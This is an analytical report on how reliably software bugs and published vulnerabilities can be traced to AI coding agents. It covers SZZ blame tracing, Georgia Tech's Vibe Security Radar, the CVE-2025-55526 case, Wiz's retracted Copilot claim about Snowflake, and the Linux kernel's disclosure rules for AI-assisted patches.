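Adjusting for commit size shows whether an agent's 300-line commit is riskier than a human's commit of the same size. But if the agent used 300 lines for something a human would have done in 100, the extra lines are part of the agent's effect on the project, and the adjustment removes the risk they add. A study should therefore report the result both with and without the adjustment.

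A controlled experiment can hold the task constant. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* uses pairs of pull requests in which the second does the same task on top of either a human's code or an agent's, to study how easy the earlier code is to build on. A study of bugs could similarly give agents and humans the same task and run the same hidden tests on both results. It would not need to trace bugs to commits, but the tasks would be less varied than in real projects and the tests would miss some bugs.

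### The case that agents are no more bug-prone

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues provide the best evidence that agents are not clearly worse than humans, because they compare the two within the same projects and quarters. If agents were clearly worse and tracing errors affected both groups equally, SZZ would still have shown agents as somewhat worse, but it showed them as slightly better in all four quarters. Some of the errors that probably affect the groups unequally should have made agents look worse. Agents that commit directly write "fix" in commit messages more often than humans do, and blame tends to stop at cleanup commits, which are more common in Claude Code's pull requests than in humans'.

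SZZ's errors would also be unlikely to hide a very large difference between agents and humans. Suppose that 5% of human commits and 15% of agent commits introduced a bug. If the original SZZ had the same error rates on both groups as it would have on human code, agents would still appear about 1.7 times as likely as humans to introduce one. For missed bugs alone to make the groups look equal, SZZ would have to find 68% of the humans' bugs but only about 26% of the agents'.

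The evidence for this view is narrow. It covers pull requests that reviewers accepted in Python projects in 2025, on tasks that people chose to give to agents, and Codex produced most of the merged agent work in the dataset. It doesn't show that agents would do as well on the work that people still keep for themselves. It also doesn't show that agents are safer than humans, because a modest difference in tasks could explain the agents' small measured advantage.

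### The case that these data cannot show it

The argument against drawing any conclusion is that the differences are small and nobody has measured how accurately SZZ traces agents' bugs. If the false-alarm rate were one percentage point lower for agents than for humans, agents with the same true bug rate would look about 11% better. An unequal error of that size is quite possible, because at a precision of 0.39 most of the commits that SZZ labels "bug-introducing" are false alarms. Agents may also receive easier tasks, which could make them look better even if SZZ made no errors.

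Anyone who considers the SZZ results too weak to show that agents are as reliable as humans should also consider the evidence that agents are less reliable inconclusive. The odds ratio of 1.62 for follow-up fixes has a lower confidence limit of 1.10, isn't adjusted for task or size, and probably misses many of the fixes that humans made. CodeRabbit's figure of 1.7 is based on 470 pull requests, and the company sells a remedy for the problem it reports. A project can still justify stricter rules for agents on other grounds, for example that it merges much of their code without any recorded human review.

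## Attributing published vulnerabilities to AI tools

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) uses a program called Vibe Security Radar to search advisories published since May 2025 for flaws that AI coding tools introduced. The program finds the fix for each flaw, traces it back to the commit that introduced the flaw, and identifies that commit's author. Its name refers to "vibe coding", in which people let an AI tool write software and barely read the result. By late March 2026 the Radar listed 78 such flaws.

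### From an advisory to a verdict

Vibe Security Radar's methods page and the project's README, by Georgia Tech SSLab, describe these steps:

1. Collect advisories from public databases, including GitHub's and the US National Vulnerability Database.
2. Find the fix by following links to commits and pull requests. If there are none, search GitHub for commits that mention the vulnerability's number, or have a language model search the project's history.
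3. Have a language model pick the security-relevant files in the fix, and run SZZ-style blame on those.
4. If blame leads to a squashed commit, use GitHub's records to find the original commits.
5. Check those commits for signatures of 40 AI tools, ignoring ordinary automation such as Dependabot, which updates a project's libraries.
6. Have a language model discard cases in which the AI commits are clearly unrelated to the flaw.
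7. Give the remaining cases to an agent, which can make up to 50 tool calls to decide whether AI-written code helped cause the flaw.

A full run downloads about 10,000 projects and needs more than two terabytes of disk space.

According to the README, step 6 has a precision of about 80%. The agent in step 7 should remove some of the remaining errors, so the precision of the published list is probably higher, but the README includes no figure for it.

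Steps 6 and 7 examine only commits with an AI signature, so they can only lower the count. They can remove a case that blame wrongly attributed to an AI tool, but they can't recover one where an agent introduced the flaw but blame traced it to a human. For example, if a person later tidied the agent's faulty line, the case may drop out at step 5.

The question in step 7, by contrast, makes overcounting more likely, because "helped cause" covers more than "introduced". An agent that only exposed a human's older unsafe function to the internet would have helped cause the vulnerability, but the Radar's front page would still present it as a flaw introduced by AI-generated code.

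According to Vibe Security Radar's notes for developers, the investigating agent replaced a system in which three models voted. The agent is probably an improvement because it can read the project's files and history, but two other models can no longer outvote its mistakes. The notes also mention scripts that select cases for a closer audit. Auditing a random sample would provide the missing precision figure.

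### 78 cases out of how many?

By 20 March 2026 the Radar had analyzed 43,849 advisories and listed 74 cases, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* (2026). Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026) break them down by the date of disclosure:

| Disclosed | Cases |
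|---|---|
| 2025, from May | About 18 |
| January 2026 | 6 |
| February 2026 | 15 |
| March 2026 | 35 |

Four days later, the dashboard of Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* showed a total of 78 cases from 46,831 advisories. The program had found a fix for only 24% of the advisories, or about 11,200. The 78 cases are 0.17% of all the advisories but 0.7% of those with a fix to trace. Neither figure is the share of vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced, because the program can't recognize unsigned AI work. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told The Register that the count is a lower bound and not a ratio.

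Zhao also argued that the count must be far too low. Claude Code alone accounts for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, so if AI had introduced only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities, its code would have to be orders of magnitude safer than people's, which he doesn't find credible.

The argument overlooks that many advisories have no known fix and that many of the flaws began in code from before agents were common. If one counts only the advisories with a known fix, the gap between 4% and the Radar's share shrinks from about 27-fold to about 6-fold. If AI tools wrote 1% of the code in which the 11,200 flaws began, and that code was as safe as people's, one would expect about 112 cases, and the Radar's 78 is not far below that. Zhao is right that a low count doesn't show AI code to be safe, but nor is it evidence that hundreds of cases are missing.

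The rise from 6 cases in January to 35 in March is also hard to interpret. Agents were writing more code, but the table counts flaws by the date they were disclosed, not the date an agent introduced them. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that the monthly number of disclosures of all kinds doubled in 2026.

One project can also move the total. Five of the ten most recent cases on the dashboard came from OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant.

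Part of any later increase will reflect how hard people and AI tools are searching for vulnerabilities. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models found in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of 629 that maintainers had repaired. The Radar can trace a flaw only after it is repaired, so its count could jump when projects work through such a backlog, even if agents have stopped making those mistakes.

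### Is the count a lower bound?

The README calls the Radar's numbers "a strict lower bound" because some AI-assisted code leaves no trace. That would follow if every listed case were correct. Otherwise, the errors have to be subtracted:

true number = cases listed − wrong cases + missed cases

The count is a lower bound only if the program has missed at least as many cases as it has wrongly included. At a precision of 80%, about 16 of the 78 would be wrong, but the program has very probably missed more than 16. OpenClaw alone had over 300 advisories, and the Radar could confirm only about 20 of them as AI-linked. If AI tools introduced 6% of the other 280, the missed cases would outnumber the wrong ones.

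So the total is probably too low, but the word "strict" is too strong, and the argument is weaker for small subtotals. For example, the Radar listed one case for Cursor in March. If that case is wrong and the program missed none, the true number is zero.

Georgia Tech could get a firmer minimum by having people check all 78 cases. If they confirmed 65, the minimum would be 65.

The project's plans could make the problem worse, because Zhao's team is building models to recognize AI-written code by its style, without signatures. In Horikawa and colleagues' test of such detectors, two out of three commits that the best detector flagged were labeled as human-written. If the Radar added cases on that kind of evidence, wrongly included cases could outnumber missed ones, and the total would no longer be a lower bound.

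### Where "five to ten times" comes from

Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that the true number of cases in open-source software is probably five to ten times what the Radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700. He gave the example of OpenClaw, saying that it relies heavily on vibe coding but that its developers have removed most traces of AI tools.

The factor fits OpenClaw if AI tools introduced 100 to 200 of its 300 flaws, or five to ten times the 20 confirmed. That is plausible for a project written largely by agents. Applying the factor to other projects is harder to justify, because OpenClaw's developers removed the signatures and most other developers may not have. Correcting OpenClaw alone would raise the total from 74 to between 154 and 254, about two to three and a half times as many. To reach 400 to 700, the 54 cases from other projects would have to represent about 300 to 500 actual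 cases.

The true number could also be higher than Zhao's estimate, since the Radar has no fix to trace for three quarters of the advisories. The estimate is an informed guess rather than a measurement. Asking developers about a random sample of the flaws that the Radar traced to unsigned commits could produce a better estimate.

### Why Claude Code tops the list

Of the 35 cases disclosed in March, 27 involved Claude Code, 4 GitHub Copilot, 2 Devin, 1 Aether, and 1 Cursor. Zhao attributes most of Claude Code's lead to the signature it leaves, whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. Claude Code is also very widely used. For both reasons, the counts don't show that Claude Code is nearly seven times as dangerous as Copilot.

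These invented figures produce the same counts for two tools, although the second is four times as risky:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Vulnerabilities introduced | 30 | 40 |
| Share of commits with a signature | 90% | 10% |
| Vulnerabilities on the list | 27 | 4 |
| True vulnerabilities per 10,000 commits | 1 | 4 |

Dividing each tool's listed vulnerabilities by its signed commits would give the right rates here (27 per 270,000 and 4 per 10,000). In practice, signed commits may differ from unsigned ones, and the tools may be popular in different kinds of projects. A hobby project that nobody attacks or audits can have many flaws and never appear in an advisory.

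Lines of code are a poor denominator for vulnerability rates. The Register cites an analytics site's figure of 30.7 billion lines that Claude Code added to public projects in 90 days, and Zhao's figure of over 15 million commits in total. Dividing the first by the second gives an average of about 2,000 lines per commit. Many of those lines are therefore probably data or generated files.

### CVE-2025-55526, from advisory to verdict

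One of the first cases on the list concerns n8n-workflows, a collection of about 2,000 ready-made automations for the program n8n. The collection comes with a small web server that people can use to search and download them. Vibe Security Radar's *CVE-2025-55526* (2025) has this chain of evidence:

| Step | The Radar's entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw | The function `download_workflow` in `api_server.py` lets attackers reach files outside the intended folder |
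| Fix | Commit 64f9f86, found by "description search" |
| Origin | Commit ff958e4 of 20 June 2025, which created `api_server.py` |
| Signature | A co-author line with Claude's name and Anthropic's address |
| Verdict | "Confirmed", with a confidence of 0.8 |

The function built the file's path with `os.path.join("workflows", filename)`. Like the museum's ticket download, it didn't check the name the visitor typed.

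According to the Radar, a human later refactored this code and kept the unsafe line. If the trace had stopped at the refactoring, the flaw would have been attributed to that human, and the case would not have been on the list.

The explanation is specific, and anyone with the two commits could check it in minutes, but the verification looks weak. The page lists the verdict as "Confirmed" but the verifier as "Unverified", while the dashboard lists a model, GPT-5.4, as the verifier for the most recent cases. The verdict came from an "investigator-override" with zero tool calls, so there is no sign in the record that an agent opened the repository at that stage. A person or another program may have examined it earlier.

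The confidence of 0.8 adds little, given that AgentSZZ was highly confident in most of its mistakes.

### What other public records confirm

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55526* (2025), supports the first row of the table. It describes the same flaw in the same function, with a severity of 9.1 out of 10, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted that a proof-of-concept attack existed. The record doesn't identify a fix or mention AI. It contains a commit ID, ee25413, which identifies a vulnerable version of the project, but a carelessly written program could mistake it for the commit that introduced the flaw.

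On the fix, the databases disagree:

- GitHub's *GHSA-c7rr-qhwx-6q49* (2025) has no link to a fix, and GitHub had not reviewed the entry.
- Mend.io's *CVE-2025-55526* (2025) recommends updating to a version called `dmca-compliance-2025-08-14`.
- PT Security's *PT-2025-34765 · Unknown · N8N-Workflows* (2025) has no information about a repaired version.

The version that Mend.io recommends seems to be named after a copyright cleanup. In *N8N Workflow Collection & Documentation*, Shahar warned anyone with a copy of the project that its history had been rewritten on 14 August 2025 to comply with the DMCA, a US copyright law. The name doesn't show whether that version also contains the security fix.

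Another difficulty is that the rewrite gave every affected commit a new ID. MITRE reserved the CVE number on 13 August, one day before the rewrite, so ee25413 may belong to the old history. The Radar traced the flaw afterwards, so its IDs probably belong to the new history. A researcher who can't find one of these commits should check an older copy of the project before concluding the record is wrong.

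*CVE-2025-55526* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists three Python libraries and Windows 11 as the vulnerable products, but not n8n-workflows. The listed products were probably what somebody had installed when testing the attack. The list may still be useful for replaying the exploit, because Windows accepts backslashes between folder names, so an attack that works there may fail on Linux.

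These records confirm the flaw but not its origin or author. The evidence for its origin and author is the Radar's trace and a co-author line, and the line shows only that Claude took part in the commit. The commit's message describes a "complete workflow naming convention overhaul" and work on the documentation system, so the commit probably contained many changes, and Claude may not have written all of them.

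### A signature that came from another commit

In August 2026 the security company Wiz wrongly announced that AI had written vulnerable code in a public GitHub project belonging to the data company Snowflake. Wiz's AI agent had used the flaw to break into Snowflake's internal Jira system. Wiz blamed AI because the commit that brought the flaw onto the main branch carried a genuine signature listing "Copilot Autofix powered by AI" as a co-author.

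The commit that Wiz attributed to Copilot Autofix was a squashed commit. According to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz's claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026), reporters at The Hacker News read the original commits and found that Copilot had changed a different file. GitHub attributes the August 2025 commit with the unsafe code to a Snowflake engineer. About eight hours after the announcement, Wiz (2026) corrected its post to say that it was unclear whether AI had assisted with the change. The Register, which had repeated the claim, changed its headline and apologized.

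The co-author line was accurate, since Copilot had contributed to the pull request. The fourth step of the Radar's process is meant to prevent this mistake, but separating a squashed commit into its original commits isn't always simple. A Hacker News commenter, vultour, noticed that the pull request as a whole removed the old, safe lines, but couldn't find which of the original commits had removed them.

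The engineer may still have used an AI tool that left no signature. Wiz maintains that Copilot reviewed the change and missed the flaw, while GitHub says Copilot never reviewed that code. Both companies have an interest in this dispute, because Google owns Wiz and Microsoft owns GitHub.

### Who is responsible for an agent's mistake

Even if Claude wrote the unsafe line in n8n-workflows, it is unclear how much responsibility the people involved bear. Somebody asked for a download function, and may have specified how it should handle file names or left security to the tool. Somebody also accepted the result, perhaps without reading it. The public records don't include the instructions or any review, and they list the commit's author only as "console-1", which doesn't identify a person.

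Earlier code probably doesn't share the blame in this case, because the commit created the file with the flaw. The danger also depends on how people run the server. The project's instructions tell users to open it at `localhost`, which only the same computer can reach, but they also show how to make it accept outside connections.

Naming the author of the faulty line at Snowflake leaves out other factors in the vulnerability. A condition in the workflow was supposed to limit who could trigger it, but the condition was always true when somebody opened an issue, so anyone could trigger the workflow that way. The engineer's change therefore did more damage than it would have with a working check. GitHub had published guidance against this unsafe pattern in July 2025, a month before the engineer's commit, and its security scan examined the file before the merge but did not flag it.

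### What the Linux kernel's rules require

Some projects settle part of the attribution question in advance. Linux maintainers agreed at a 2025 meeting that a human must be accountable for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Linux 7.0 introduced the written rules.

Every Linux kernel patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies the right to submit the code. *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the kernel documentation, allows only humans to add that line. The person who submits a patch must review all its AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, and take full responsibility for the contribution. A separate "Assisted-by" line discloses the AI's help.

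The first version of the rules, in the Linux 7.0 kernel documentation, required the `Assisted-by` line to name the agent and its model version. The current text requires only `Assisted-by: LLM`. Christian Brauner, who wrote the change, argued that the names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet (2026) put the proposal to other developers in July in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the lines before accepting patches.

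Researchers can still use the shorter line to find AI-assisted patches, but not to compare tools or models. They also can't assume a patch without the line is human-written, because maintainers may have removed it. In the same discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording how the model helped, for example with `[design, codegen, tests]`. This would be more useful for attribution than a product name, because it would distinguish a model that wrote the code from one that only wrote the tests.

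The rules also require an AI assistant that repairs a bug to add a "Fixes:" tag and, if the bug isn't trivial, to first try to demonstrate it with a test. The tests should make it easier to confirm which commit introduced a bug, but language models will now write more of the tags that researchers use as reference answers.

### Holding people answerable and recording the tool

The best argument for holding submitters answerable is that they can reduce the risk. They can give the agent clearer instructions, read its code, run more tests or decide not to submit the code. Maintainers can also question them and refuse their next patch. If "the AI wrote it" were an acceptable excuse, contributors would have less reason to check the agent's work.

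This rule works less well when people submit more code than they can review. Zhao points out that even teams that review code won't catch everything when machines write half of it. Holding someone responsible for a patch doesn't give them more time to review it, so a project that accepts many agent patches also needs enough reviewers or a limit on submissions.

Recording which AI tool wrote the code makes the tool's repeated mistakes easier to find and fix. In Georgia Tech's account, Zhao warns that AI models repeat their mistakes across projects, so an attacker who finds one can search thousands of other projects for the same pattern. Defenders can do the same search if they know which code came from the tool, and its maker can look for the cause and correct it. If the commit history names only the human submitters, repeated mistakes by one model look unrelated.

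A project can do both, as the kernel does, and has little reason to choose between them. Developers may leave out the disclosure if it brings them suspicion or extra work, so projects should apply the same standard of review to a patch with or without it. If the disclosure says only "LLM" and omits the model's name, it won't help anyone find the affected patches when one version of a model turns out to make a particular mistake. A project that objects to advertising in its commit messages could record the model version in a separate log.

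### Wording that fits the evidence

A finding should claim no more than its weakest necessary step supports. For a single vulnerability, these sentences suit different levels of evidence:

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Weak: blame leads to a commit with an AI signature, but nobody has checked the original commits or the code before it | "The commit that last changed the vulnerable line lists Claude as a co-author. Who introduced the flaw is not known." |
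| Moderate: somebody has confirmed the fix and compared the code before and after the original commit, which has a genuine signature | "A commit made with help from Claude appears to have introduced the flaw. How much of the code Claude wrote is not known." |
| Strong: a replay or careful reading confirms the origin, and a session log or line-level record shows that the agent wrote the faulty code | "Claude wrote the code that introduced the flaw. A developer submitted it, and the project merged it." |

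None of these sentences assigns responsibility. Even with strong evidence that Claude wrote the code, the claim "Claude was responsible" would need support from the instructions it was given and the review of the code. If a log showed that the developer had asked for file names to be checked and the agent had left out the check, a report could state exactly that.

Wiz's evidence was too weak to support its wording. Wiz could safely have written that the merged commit listed Copilot Autofix as a co-author.

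The Radar's explanation for CVE-2025-55526 would be moderate evidence if somebody confirmed it in the repository. Until then, it is fair to write, "Georgia Tech's tracker traces this flaw to a June 2025 commit that lists Claude as a co-author, but other public records confirm only the flaw." An accurate description of the whole list is "78 published vulnerabilities that the Radar linked to AI-marked commits", not "78 vulnerabilities caused by AI tools".
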